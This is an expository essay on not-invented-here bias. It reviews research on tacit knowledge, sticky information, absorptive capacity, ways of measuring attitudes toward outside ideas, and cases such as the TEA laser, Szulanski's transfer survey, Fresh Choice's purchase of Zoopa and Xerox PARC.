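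One case from the Irish group shows how a second person can find a use for outside knowledge that the first person missed. An engineer learned of a plastic that toothpaste manufacturers were starting to use and thought it might make catheters more flexible. The group built several prototypes, but none worked well enough. A well-connected colleague then noticed that the technique used to make one prototype might help with crimping stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. It did, and the group applied for a patent. If the engineer had reported only that the plastic had failed, the group would probably have missed this use of the technique.

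Companies cannot easily replace a gatekeeper by appointing one. Whelan and colleagues cite research by Nochur and Allen (1992) in which formal appointments failed, mainly because appointees lacked the networking skills of people who had taken on the role unprompted. In the 1981 paper, Katz and Tushman report that every gatekeeper at the facility they studied had been in the same project group for at least two years. They advise managers to help existing gatekeepers by putting them on suitable projects and seating them near their colleagues.

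A formal title can make a gatekeeper's role harder to perform. Engineers bring a gatekeeper their mistakes and half-formed questions, and Katz and Tushman warn that engineers may stop if they fear the gatekeeper will judge them. Promotion to management could have the same effect, even if the gatekeeper still keeps up with the journals.

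## When is outside research hard to use rather than unwelcome?

A group may welcome the outside research its gatekeeper brings in and still fail to use it. The inventors may have assumed a skill that the group's members lack, or left out a detail because they did not know it mattered. Improving the members' opinion of outsiders would not help, because they already want to use the work.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

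The physical chemist Michael Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled people follow rules without knowing that they do. Know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Von Hippel's *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) gives the example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly because they never completely empty their lungs, but probably don't know it. Polanyi concluded that people can pass on such skills only by example, from master to apprentice.

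The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge in science more broadly, as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that nobody can set out, or has yet set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Some tacit knowledge is therefore a fact that somebody could write down once they noticed it. An AI agent's report of an experiment could leave out such facts if nobody knows which settings mattered.

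Collins studied a Russian measurement that nobody in the West could repeat for about 20 years. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. They hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, using a technique too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group repeated the result only after its members had visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team had visited Glasgow. Collins attributed only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

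### Copying a laser

An earlier study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed several laboratories as they tried to copy the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. This gas laser worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half of that. In 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser either worked or did not, so he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one.

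Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Of the 12 main transfers of information he mapped, four involved people moving for a long period.

The length of a wire was one detail missing from the articles. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not how far apart they should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

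Even visits often failed, because the source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. In another case, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One laboratory found this impossible. Two others built working lasers without it, one by filing the electrodes roughly to shape from templates and the other, an American laboratory, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

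Tacit knowledge does not explain all the difficulty, because some scientists also withheld information. They were competing for grants and feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas. A common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. Some early articles also deliberately left out details that could have been written down, which left readers as stuck as missing tacit knowledge did.

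The laboratories that needed help did not always look for it. Collins estimates that cooperating on the electrodes could have saved about six months and £2,000. Yet when scientists learned from his interviews who else was working on the laser, they arranged no new contacts. He later told one laboratory about usable progress at another, but the first laboratory did not follow up. He attributes the lack of cooperation mainly to competition. But he did not measure what the laboratories thought of one another's work, so low opinions of that work may also have contributed.

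The case also suggests a limit to what gatekeepers can do. Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985), as quoted on a web page titled *Collins*, reports that no scientist succeeded in building the laser when the informant was a "middle man". A gatekeeper who has only read about a method can tell colleagues that it exists and why it matters, but those colleagues may still need to meet someone who has used it.

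### Why some information is costly to move

Von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends partly on who wants the information. For example, a mathematician may be able to use a program for generating fractals immediately, while an artist would first have to learn some mathematics.

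Tacit knowledge is only one kind of sticky information, as von Hippel notes in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*. Information can also be sticky when every piece of it is easy to write down. An engineer designing a machine for a factory may need only a few facts about the factory but, not knowing in advance which ones, might have to collect nearly all of them. Information is also harder to transfer when the recipient lacks the necessary skills or the owner charges for access.

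Transferring know-how can be expensive even when both sides cooperate fully. Von Hippel cites Teece (1977), who studied 26 international technology transfers. Sending and absorbing know-how took between 2% and 59% of total project costs, with an average of 19%. These figures exclude the knowledge contained in equipment, blueprints and technical specifications. A group may therefore hesitate to use outside work because it has estimated the expense correctly, not because it is biased.

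Von Hippel argues that when information is "sticky", or hard to transfer, people tend to solve a problem where the information is. If two places each hold some of it, the work may move back and forth. Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards and found that problem-solving moved between factory and laboratory about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. The engineers needed to see the fault in the factory but also needed the laboratory's equipment and expertise.

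Going back and forth is expensive, so people may divide a problem into parts that each need information from only one place. They may also pay to make some of the information easier to move. Chip manufacturers did both by building their knowledge of what their factories could produce into design software, which customers used to design custom chips themselves. Customers no longer had to explain every detail of their needs to the manufacturer.

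Most of this is reasoning supported by examples, though von Hippel's *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (1998) reports that initial empirical work has found a link between stickiness and where people solve problems. If he is right, a group may have good reason to build its own version of something that already exists. The laboratory that spent four months on its own drift correction may have known many small facts about its instruments that the outside code did not account for, and adapting that code might have taken even longer.

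However, high transfer costs do not prove that a group is willing to use outside research. Von Hippel deliberately defines stickiness to cover these costs whatever their cause, including the choices of information seekers and providers as well as the nature of the information.

### What made 122 transfers difficult?

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) directly compared motivation with other barriers to transferring good practices between units of the same company. The study covered eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the unit that had the practice, one to the unit receiving it and one to a third party. He received 271 responses, a rate of 61%, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices, including software development procedures and a method of accounting for costs.

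The questionnaires covered nine possible barriers and the trouble that arose before, during and after the transfer. Szulanski analysed them with canonical correlation, which weights the barriers and the measures of trouble so that the two weighted combinations correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was .87. The weights show how much each barrier contributed.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
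| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | .53 |
| Causal ambiguity (nobody can say exactly why the practice works) | .34 |
| Laborious and distant relationship between the units | .33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | .18 |
| Company setting does not support transfers | .10 |
| Source does not seem reliable | .09 |
| Practice is unproven | .09 |
| Source lacks motivation | .05 |
| Recipient lacks the ability to retain new practices | −.25 |

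The last weight is negative, so units that were better at keeping up new practices tended to have more trouble. Szulanski suggests that early in a transfer this ability may partly reflect how firmly a unit holds on to its old routines.

These results challenge the attitude account. Szulanski treats not-invented-here bias as part of the recipient's lack of motivation, which should have had one of the largest weights if reluctance were the main obstacle. Its weight was only about a third of that for absorptive capacity. Managers usually blame failed transfers on poor motivation, but Szulanski concludes that incentives alone are a poor remedy, and that companies might do better to build the units' ability to learn and bring them into closer contact.

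Only 101 of the 271 responses came from recipients, so the measure of motivation does not rest on self-report alone. A reluctant unit could not have hidden its reluctance as easily from the other respondents. But the measure may still miss the bias. Its 14 yes-or-no items asked whether the recipient "saw benefit in" activities such as planning the transfer and training staff. A manager can see the benefit of training and still believe that the other unit's practice is inferior. Another scale covered the source's reliability, but many of its items were about things like the source's resources and past results, and none asked how the recipient felt about outside ideas.

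The choice of companies and transfers probably made motivation look less important too. Szulanski selected companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to do so. If most units were fairly willing, differences in willingness could explain little. He also reports that abandoned transfers were hard to find, and respondents described transfers in which the recipient had already used the practice for four to eight months. Such a sample would leave out units that refused at the start, including the German engineering firms that turned down every outside proposal. The study can therefore show what makes a transfer difficult after a unit has agreed to it, but it provides little evidence about why units refuse.

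Some of the questions also overlap. One question about trouble was whether the recipient knew what to ask the source, and one about absorptive capacity was whether it had the necessary skills. Answers to such similar questions would correlate whatever caused the trouble. Other questions about absorptive capacity were whether the recipient had a clear vision for the transfer and had divided up responsibilities. An unenthusiastic unit might do neither, and the survey would then record its reluctance as inability. A poor relationship could also result from contempt for the other unit, although Szulanski counts such a relationship as a knowledge barrier because it obstructs the flow of knowledge.

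The main analysis used only 87 of the 271 responses because of missing answers. The three largest weights kept their order when Szulanski repeated the analysis with 142 responses, but he warns that the sample may be too small to give stable values for the others, including motivation. The study was also correlational, so it cannot show that any barrier caused the difficulty. It is still good evidence that willing groups often have difficulty with outside knowledge, but much weaker evidence that attitudes matter little.

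### Why a group needs research of its own

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that the ability to use outside knowledge depends on prior knowledge, because people learn new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first language. A firm that does its own research acquires this kind of background as a by-product, which makes other people's findings easier to use.

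Their model of a firm's technical knowledge, in simplified form, is:

*K* = *R* + *a*(*R*) × (*S* + *E*)

Here *K* is the knowledge the firm gains and *R* is the knowledge from its own research. *S* is what it could learn from competitors and *E* is what it could learn from outside the industry, for example from universities. The firm can use only a fraction *a* of *S* and *E*, and the fraction rises with its own research.

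Suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available, and a firm that produces 20 units of its own can use 30% of the outside knowledge, for a total of 50 units. If the firm halves its own research and can then use only 10% of the outside knowledge, its total falls to 20. It has lost 30 units by cutting its own research by 10. These numbers are invented, and the effect disappears when outside knowledge is so easy to absorb that no expertise is needed.

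Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units in 318 American firms. They could not observe absorptive capacity, so they looked at spending on research and development. If firms need their own research to learn from others, they should spend more when the useful outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less tailored to a firm's needs. In one version of the analysis, spending rose with the relevance of the basic sciences to an industry (a coefficient of .189) and fell slightly with the relevance of the applied sciences (−.080).

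This fits the argument but does not show that the firms that spent more made better use of outside research, since industries close to basic science could spend more for other reasons. Evidence from agriculture bears more directly on borrowing. Evenson and Kislev (1973), whom von Hippel cites, found that little knowledge is borrowed where no local research takes place.

If the argument is right, some duplication is less wasteful than it seems. A laboratory that builds its own drift correction may learn enough to judge the next outside method quickly. This is a reason to continue some related research, but not to rebuild everything outsiders produce.

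Cohen and Levinthal also offer two explanations of apparent not-invented-here bias that do not require dislike of outsiders. In the first, a group's members share so much expertise and local shorthand that the group struggles to absorb outside ideas. Cohen and Levinthal suggest this may explain why Katz and Allen's long-serving groups had less outside contact, although it does not explain why those groups also talked less among themselves.

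They call the second explanation lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field gradually loses the ability to recognize important developments there, so it sees no reason to invest again, and catching up becomes more expensive. The original decision may have been reasonable given what the firm knew, and look like a mistake only in retrospect.

Lockout can also begin with prejudice. A group that dismisses a new field because of who works in it will not learn the basics, and after several years it may be unable to use the results. Testing the members' skills at that point would reveal their lack of absorptive capacity but not the attitude that caused it.

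### Signs that a group will not or cannot use outside work

If a group can't use outside research because its members lack know-how, a visit from the inventors should make a difference, but a different name on the paper should not. If the group is unwilling because its members undervalue the source, a different name would probably make a difference and a visit would probably not. The table lists signs an observer could use to tell the two cases apart, drawing on this reasoning, the laser study and Szulanski's questionnaire items.

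Each sign can mislead on its own. A group that is unable to use outside research may ask no questions because it does not know what to ask. Someone who is unwilling to use the research may sincerely believe in the technical obstacles they list. A capable group can also look unable if the source holds back details.

| What to look at | Points to "will not use" | Points to "cannot use" |
|---|---|---|
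| Attempts to use the work | Nobody tries it, or people give up at the first fault | People try several times and cannot get it to work |
| Contact with the source | Nobody follows up a useful lead | Members visit, call and ask detailed questions |
| Reasons for not using it | Reasons concern the source, or change whenever someone answers them | Reasons name a missing skill, part or step |
| Response to practical help from the source | Use hardly changes | Use increases |
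| Response when a trusted colleague offers the same work with no extra help | Use increases | Use hardly changes |
| Other groups with similar skills and equipment | Many of them use it | Most of them fail too |
| Changes to the method | Members ignore expert advice without a local reason | Members try to fit it to local equipment |
| When the difficulty begins | Before anyone agrees to try it | During set-up or early use |

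## Why do people discount ideas from outside their group, and how is that measured?

A group with the skills to use an outside method may still reject it because the method threatens something its members value. For example, an engineer may feel less competent if a stranger solves her problem. Antons and Piller explain not-invented-here bias by what people gain from a negative attitude toward outside knowledge, which psychologists call the attitude's functions.

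Researchers have measured people's attitudes toward outside ideas with questionnaires and reaction-time tests. They have also looked for the effects of those attitudes in the patents inventors cite and the ideas managers approve. These records can show bias only if the researchers hold the quality of the ideas constant, and most of the field studies do not.

### What people gain from the attitude

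In Antons and Piller's model, a negative attitude toward outside knowledge leads to a familiar error of judgement, such as looking only for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The error makes that knowledge seem less useful or more costly than it is. Culture and incentives also affect behaviour, so an engineer might use an outside design she dislikes if her bonus depends on it.

Piller's slides link each of five functions to an error. Most of the examples below come from Hannen and colleagues.

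| Function of the attitude | Error it sets off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting self-esteem | Self-serving bias: crediting success to one's own ability and blaming failure on circumstances | An engineer has to build in a foreign company's technology and feels that it threatens her identity as an engineer |
| Protecting the group | Intergroup bias: rating one's own group above others | Combustion-engine engineers at a carmaker reject electric motors |
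| Gaining rewards and avoiding losses | Ownership bias: valuing one's own things above similar things | A developer enjoys having had a brilliant idea and defends it against outside alternatives |
| Expressing values | Omission bias: preferring to do nothing when the outcome is uncertain | An environmentalist rejects an idea that involves a potentially toxic material |
| Keeping one's beliefs consistent | Confirmation bias: seeking and favouring information that fits one's beliefs | A specialist reads only the results that support an established method |

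The first two functions can also protect established expertise. Combustion engineers have spent years acquiring skills that would lose value if their company switched to electric motors. A comment on Piller's slides describes R&D employees who fear that asking outsiders for help would "prove" they were stupid. But a self-interested objection can still be correct, since the combustion engineers may also know of a real flaw in the electric motor.

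Not all of the table's examples show not-invented-here bias. The environmentalist would presumably reject the toxic material even if a close colleague had suggested it. Omission bias could stall a group's own projects as easily as outside ones. Antons and Piller's model is conceptual. It brings together errors psychologists had already studied, and the links between particular functions and errors still need testing.

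### Favouring one's own group

People favour their own group even when membership means almost nothing. *Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites the classic experiment by Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in which people assigned to groups at random preferred members of their own group, although they had never interacted with them.

In that experiment, people divided rewards between anonymous members of the two groups. Dividing rewards is different from judging whether a result is true, so the experiment shows how easily favouritism starts but not how much it distorts technical judgement.

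Companies may strengthen this favouritism when they teach newcomers to identify with the firm. Hannen and colleagues describe research by Burcharth and Fosfuri (2015) on small and medium-sized Danish companies, which linked practices for socializing newcomers to overly positive views of the company's own knowledge and negative attitudes toward outside knowledge. This association was stronger in companies with less specialized knowledge.

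### Ownership and the IKEA effect

People also tend to overvalue things they have made themselves, which psychologists call the IKEA effect after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In one experiment in *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had people fold origami and then bid to keep it. The makers bid about 23 cents on average, while other people bid about 5 cents for the same amateur work and about 27 cents for origami folded by experts. The makers therefore valued their own work almost as highly as others valued the experts' work.

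This experiment comes closer to isolating bias than most field studies because makers and non-makers bid on the same objects. Still, a maker may want a paper crane as a souvenir without believing it is well folded, just as a researcher might be fond of her own software but admit that another program works better.

The IKEA effect can explain why a group keeps a solution it built, but it is less able to explain why the group built one. In the example of the laboratory that spent four months correcting for instrument drift, the work could have made its members fond of their method. But the effect can't explain why they ignored the existing code at the start, unless they already felt they owned the problem. The effect should also lead researchers to undervalue their own group's work when they had no part in it.

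People do not always overvalue what they make. GZERO Media's *Should you trust someone who pitches an idea with confidence?* reports a study in which managers overestimated the value of their own ideas by 42%, while employees underestimated theirs by 11%. If this second-hand summary is accurate, a person's rank can outweigh the tendency to overvalue their own work.

### Giving one's own estimate too much weight

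Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people factual questions, such as the year of a historical event. Participants gave an estimate, saw someone else's and then gave a final answer. They moved toward the advice but gave more weight to their original estimate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. The weights come from a simple formula:

final estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × advice

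Suppose someone first guesses 1840, sees advice of 1880 and settles on 1852. She has moved 30% of the way toward the advice, so *w* is 0.7. Shifts of about this size are common in experiments on advice.

If the two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best value of *w* is 0.5. If each person's estimate has an average squared error of 1, weighting the two equally reduces the error to 0.50, and giving 70% of the weight to one's own estimate and 30% to the advice reduces it to 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). A person who underweights advice by this much therefore still gets 84% of the possible improvement over ignoring it.

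A weight of 0.7 on one's own estimate can also be the best choice, if the adviser's average squared error is about 2.3 times one's own. A specialist who knows that her adviser is less accurate should therefore keep most of her first estimate, so part of her discount is justified.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them, but not the reasons behind someone else's. This explanation doesn't depend on hostility or group membership, so people may discount a teammate, a rival or a machine in the same way. To show not-invented-here bias, researchers would need to find that people discount an outsider's advice more than a teammate's when the two are equally accurate.

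### Measuring the attitude

Some people will hide a negative attitude toward outside knowledge and others will not know they have one, so a questionnaire alone can miss it. Antons and colleagues therefore developed both a questionnaire and an implicit association test, in four studies with 1,238 participants in total. They drew on a model that divides an attitude into thoughts, feelings and inclinations to act.

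In an implicit association test, a person sorts words or pictures as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, items related to outside knowledge share a key with unpleasant words, and items related to inside knowledge share a key with pleasant ones. Another round reverses the pairings. Someone who responds faster in the first round probably associates outside knowledge more closely with unpleasant things.

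Antons and colleagues report evidence that their measures are reliable and that scores are related to outcomes the attitude should affect (criterion validity). In a later survey of 565 R&D projects, Hannen and colleagues found that a more negative attitude was associated with less use of outside knowledge and, through that, less successful projects. Piller's slides describe the sample as "very conservative" because every participant was already working with an outside partner. The survey would have missed people who refused such work altogether.

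Survey participants judged a recent project of their own, so the direction of influence is uncertain. If an outside partner had performed badly, the project's failure could have caused the participant's low opinion of outside knowledge.

The implicit test is harder to fake, but neither measure accounts for the reliability of the outside source, so neither can separate a justified discount from an excessive one. For example, an engineer who has received years of faulty parts from suppliers may associate outside work with unpleasant things for good reason. Psychologists also dispute how well implicit association tests predict what individuals do, and a manager should not use one to decide which engineers are biased.

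Some questionnaires record conditions that might produce the bias rather than the attitude itself. Piller's slides reproduce a 12-item checklist by the management scholar Vijay Govindarajan, with statements such as "Our employees have long tenure in the company". People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and a total of 36 or more is supposed to indicate a significant bias toward the status quo. But someone who chose the middle answer every time would score exactly 36. A company could also have all the conditions on the checklist, such as promotion from within, and still judge outside ideas fairly.

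### Which inventions do inventors cite?

*Not Invented Here? Innovation in Company Towns* (Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell, 2009) used patents to study inventors who had few other companies around them. It compared 72 of the most inventive metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada and classified 12 as company towns, where one firm dominated local invention. Kodak, for example, held about 48% of the patents from Rochester, New York, and General Electric about 72% of those from Albany.

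The study measured how often a patent cited earlier patents by the same firm. Firms in some fields do this more than others, so Agrawal and colleagues matched each company-town patent with one from elsewhere that had the same application year, covered a similar technology and came from a laboratory in the same size category. In large laboratories, 28% of citations in company-town patents were to the firm's own patents, compared with 22% in the matched patents. In small laboratories, the figure was 12% for both groups.

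The result for small laboratories suggests that isolation alone does not make inventors favor their own laboratory's work. But any laboratory with at least 400 patents over the 11 years counted as large, so one of Kodak's 5,304 Rochester patents could be matched with a patent from a laboratory that had less than a tenth as many of its own to cite. A separate regression adjusted for the number of patents available to cite, and the odds of citing one's own laboratory rather than work from outside the area were still more than three times as high in company towns.

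Neither analysis controlled for the quality or relevance of the cited inventions. Kodak's inventors may have cited Kodak because it had done the best earlier work on their problem. Citations are also an imperfect record of what inventors used, since patent examiners add some of them.

Another of the study's results is better explained by habit than by prejudice. Of the patents that large company-town laboratories cited, 79% were ones they had never cited before, compared with 83% elsewhere. The gap remained when Agrawal and colleagues left out citations to the firm's own work. Inventors who return to the same outside patents every year may be slow to look for new ones, but they are not rejecting outsiders' ideas.

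If these inventors had been ignoring much better outside work, their own inventions might have suffered. Patents from large company-town laboratories received about 8% fewer later citations than matched patents, a modest difference. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the causes of the inward focus are unclear. They note that a firm may choose an isolated location to keep its knowledge from competitors, which would also reduce its access to theirs.

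University scientists might treat outside ideas differently from industry researchers, since they can build a reputation by extending someone else's work. In *Knowledge Transfer in Academia*, Große Kathöfer and Leker studied the question in universities and examined the influence of a scientist's research discipline, among other factors. Comparing disciplines does not hold the quality of outside ideas constant. Scientists in one field may use less outside work because less of it is relevant or reliable, so differences between fields can suggest where to look for bias without establishing that it exists.

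### Do managers prefer ideas from their own unit?

Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, studied how managers at a large consumer goods company judged proposals from the company's own employees. Managers favoured ideas from people in their own division and facility, especially if the unit was small or had high status.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within* adds that the company received about 10,000 ideas between 2006 and 2008 and that managers rated about 42% of them favourably. Ideas from a manager's own unit did "almost 16 percent" better than the baseline. Their approval rate would be about 49% if that is a relative increase on 42%, or about 58% if it means percentage points.

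The study is good evidence of a preference, but it does not show how much of that preference was undeserved. Sorenson calls it a subtle psychological bias, which may be right, but the proposals were real and no experimenter varied the name or unit attached to an idea. Employees may write better proposals for problems their own unit understands, and their manager may be better able to see the value of those proposals. Even if managers inside and outside the unit rated the same idea differently, the insider might know more about it.

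Removing the proposer's name gives a better test. In *Hierarchical similarity biases in idea evaluation*, Schweisfurth, Zaggl and colleagues (2017) examined a company's internal crowdfunding scheme and found a bias related to how similar evaluators and proposers were in rank. The bias was stronger for novel ideas. It was absent when proposers were anonymous, as one would expect if evaluators were responding to the person. However, if proposers chose whether to remain anonymous, the anonymous ideas might have differed from the rest in other ways.

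Dahlander and colleagues held idea quality constant by randomly hiding who proposed each idea and comparing ratings of the same idea with and without that information. At a large technology company, 38 managers each judged 48 recent ideas from a pool of 412, without knowing they were in an experiment. They saw the proposer's name, unit and location for about half the ideas, and none of these details for the rest.

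In 1,837 ratings on a seven-point scale, hiding the proposer's name made no clear difference to the scores managers gave ideas from their own unit or their own country. If managers favoured their own unit, its ideas should have scored lower with the name hidden. Instead, their scores rose by an estimated 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.47.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the study of the consumer goods company, but its estimate is imprecise. Only about 13% of the ratings, or roughly 240, were for ideas from the manager's own unit. The data are consistent with favouritism of 0.4 points, which would matter given an average score of only 3.3. Managers also disagreed widely about the same ideas, which makes a small bias harder to detect.

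Dahlander and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 1,543 participants, which tested only for bias based on the proposer's gender and again found none. They acknowledge that their result is less robust for units and locations. People at the company suggested that its engineers cared more about ideas than about who proposed them. The online experiment makes this explanation less likely for gender, but a focus on ideas could still explain the lack of favouritism toward one's own unit.

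The managers may also have had little reason to favour their own unit. They were rating early ideas, did not make the final selection and had few budget limits, so giving another unit a high score did almost no harm to their own. Favouritism might appear when two units compete for the same money. Hiding names would not remove a preference for ideas written in a unit's familiar vocabulary, because the managers saw the original descriptions in both conditions.

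## When do managers prefer outsiders' ideas to those of colleagues?

Managers sometimes value an outsider's idea more than a colleague's, the reverse of not-invented-here bias. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (Menon and Pfeffer, 2003) studied two American companies where this happened. Menon and Pfeffer argue that praising a colleague's idea can help a rival for promotion, while borrowing from another company earns a manager credit for keeping up with the market. They also argue that managers can inspect inside ideas more closely and so notice more of their flaws.

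### A rival that became a colleague

In 1997, Menon and Pfeffer began studying knowledge transfer at Fresh Choice, a chain of 51 salad-buffet restaurants. Three months later, Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, a four-restaurant competitor whose founders had thought of it while sitting in a Fresh Choice. Menon and Pfeffer conducted 26 interviews with executives, managers and staff of the two chains. They had not expected the purchase to change what people at Fresh Choice thought of Zoopa's ideas.

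While the chains were competitors, people at Fresh Choice called Zoopa's staff "bright" and "creative". Fresh Choice tried out roasted chicken and pizza, which Zoopa already served, and opened a restaurant with warmer colours and an open kitchen like Zoopa's. It also drew on Zoopa's training materials. Its director of strategic planning told the board that buying Zoopa would bring in intellectual capital as well as restaurants.

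After the purchase, Fresh Choice executives complained about Zoopa's food costs, waste and managers, and focused on cutting its expenses. They showed little interest in its recipes or its approach to service. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined the company left within three months of the deal closing.

A badly handled merger could have had the same result, but the Zoopa managers said that Fresh Choice had made them feel welcome and respected. The executives may instead have learned more about Zoopa, which is harder to rule out. Before the purchase they could see its sales, service and atmosphere, and afterwards they could also see how much food it threw away, so their earlier admiration may have been the mistake. The case is evidence that their opinion fell once Zoopa was part of the company, but not that the lower opinion was less accurate.

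### An inside idea that an outsider developed too

At Xerox, interest in an idea rose after an outside company took it up. Researchers at PARC, its Palo Alto research centre, started the Documents.com project in the mid-1990s. It let people print, summarize or translate documents on the web and pay by the click. The team was about three years ahead of outside competitors, but one executive called the project an "ugly baby", and by 1999 Xerox had cut off its funding.

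Then Impresse, an outside firm, began offering an overlapping service. Xerox sent two managers to see a demonstration and consider a partnership or a purchase. The managers described Impresse as focused, sophisticated and elegant.

Xerox had some good reasons to take the idea more seriously by then. Investors had put a high value on Impresse, and PARC's chief scientist said that three years earlier it had not been clear that the idea was right. Some preference for outside ideas is also warranted because a large company rarely hears about start-ups that fail, so the outside ideas that reach it have usually passed a test that its own early projects have not.

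Another of Menon and Pfeffer's examples has the same problem. American managers ignored many of the quality-control methods of W. Edwards Deming, a fellow American, until Japanese companies adopted them. The methods may have become more attractive because they now came from abroad, but by then managers could also see how well they worked.

Market evidence does not easily explain what happened to Documents.com. If Impresse had shown that the idea was good, PARC's version should have become more attractive too. Yet its researchers were still working without funding and looking for outside customers while Xerox courted Impresse. Impresse may have had the better product, since Documents.com lacked passwords and had a poor user interface. The case also relies on 13 interviews, some with PARC researchers who had reason to feel that the company had wronged them. It may be an unusually clear example,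 because PARC's chief scientist suggested the project after Menon and Pfeffer told him what they wanted to study.

### Credit for learning from a competitor

Menon and Pfeffer also surveyed people outside the two companies. In one survey, 42 experienced managers on a Stanford programme rated how important several kinds of learning were to their organization's success. They gave learning from outsiders an average of 4.3 out of 5 and learning from other parts of their own organization 3.9. But the items about outsiders included learning from customers, which a manager can rate highly without preferring an outsider's idea to a colleague's.

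In a second survey, Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 MBA students to imagine running a hotel chain and evaluating two managers. The managers had performed about equally well, so their results gave little reason to favor either. One had introduced services that another hotel in the chain already offered, and the other had introduced services from a chief competitor. The students rated both managers on seven-point scales and gave each a bonus of up to $100.

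| Average rating | Learned from another hotel in the chain | Learned from a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Creativity | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Competence | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Effect on the manager's status | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Likelihood of promotion | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Bonus | $42.31 | $57.10 |

The manager who had learned from the competitor received a bonus about 35% larger. If real employers do the same, ambitious managers have good reason to look outside the company, even when a colleague has an equally useful idea. Part of the difference may be fair, since finding out how a competitor works probably takes more effort than phoning another hotel in the chain.

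The students rated the borrowers, not the ideas, so the survey does not show that they thought the competitor's services were better. It also only partly supports the claim that learning from a colleague lowers a manager's status. On the status scale, 4 meant that borrowing neither helped nor hurt the manager. Learning inside the chain averaged 4.7, so students expected it to raise the manager's status slightly, though less than learning from a competitor would. However, the scenario did not describe the other hotel's manager as a rival, and a loss of status seems most likely when two people want the same job.

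### How close inspection lowers an idea's value

Menon and Pfeffer's other explanation is familiarity, which can make managers doubt colleagues' ideas even without rivalry. An executive at Xerox said that people had worked with the PARC scientists "year after year after year" and had seen them "dream wild things". He knew much less about the people at Impresse, so he found it easier to trust the investors who had backed them.

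Suppose an inside idea and an outside idea each have ten flaws. A manager who works down the corridor from the inside team finds eight flaws in the inside idea, but only three in the outsider's finished product. All 11 are real flaws, but the manager wrongly concludes that the outside idea has fewer. In the terms used for not-invented-here bias, the manager's excess discount on outside work is negative, because the outside idea gets more credit than its quality deserves.

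Scarcity may add to managers' preference for outside knowledge. Such knowledge often takes more time and money to obtain, and Menon and Pfeffer suggest that people who have spent that time and money become committed to believing it was worthwhile. They base this partly on earlier psychological research, and their two cases do not separate this cause from the others.

People who prefer outside knowledge do not necessarily use more of it. Menon and Pfeffer cite a study by Darr and colleagues (1995), which found that business units benefited more from the knowledge of units in the same franchise than from that of units in other franchises. Colleagues are easier to reach, so their knowledge can spread even if people do not think highly of it. A company that overlooks its own employees' knowledge also loses the kind that is hardest to get elsewhere. When Zoopa was a competitor, Fresh Choice could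 copy the look of its restaurants. After buying Zoopa, Fresh Choice could have asked its managers how they ran them, but the managers soon left, partly out of frustration that the company made so little use of what they knew.

### Does a threatening rival make an idea more or less attractive?

Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, tested the status explanation more directly by comparing rivals at the same organization with rivals at a competitor. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the same title, the participants were MBA students who wrote about their experiences of rivalry and rated their emotional reactions, which the researchers used to measure threat. The researchers measured how much participants valued a rival's knowledge by asking how much time and money they would spend learning about it and how likely they would be to use it.

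People who felt more threatened by a rival avoided that rival's knowledge more if the rival worked in their own organization, but pursued it more if the rival worked at another one. People also expected to lose more status by using an inside rival's knowledge, so they valued that knowledge less.

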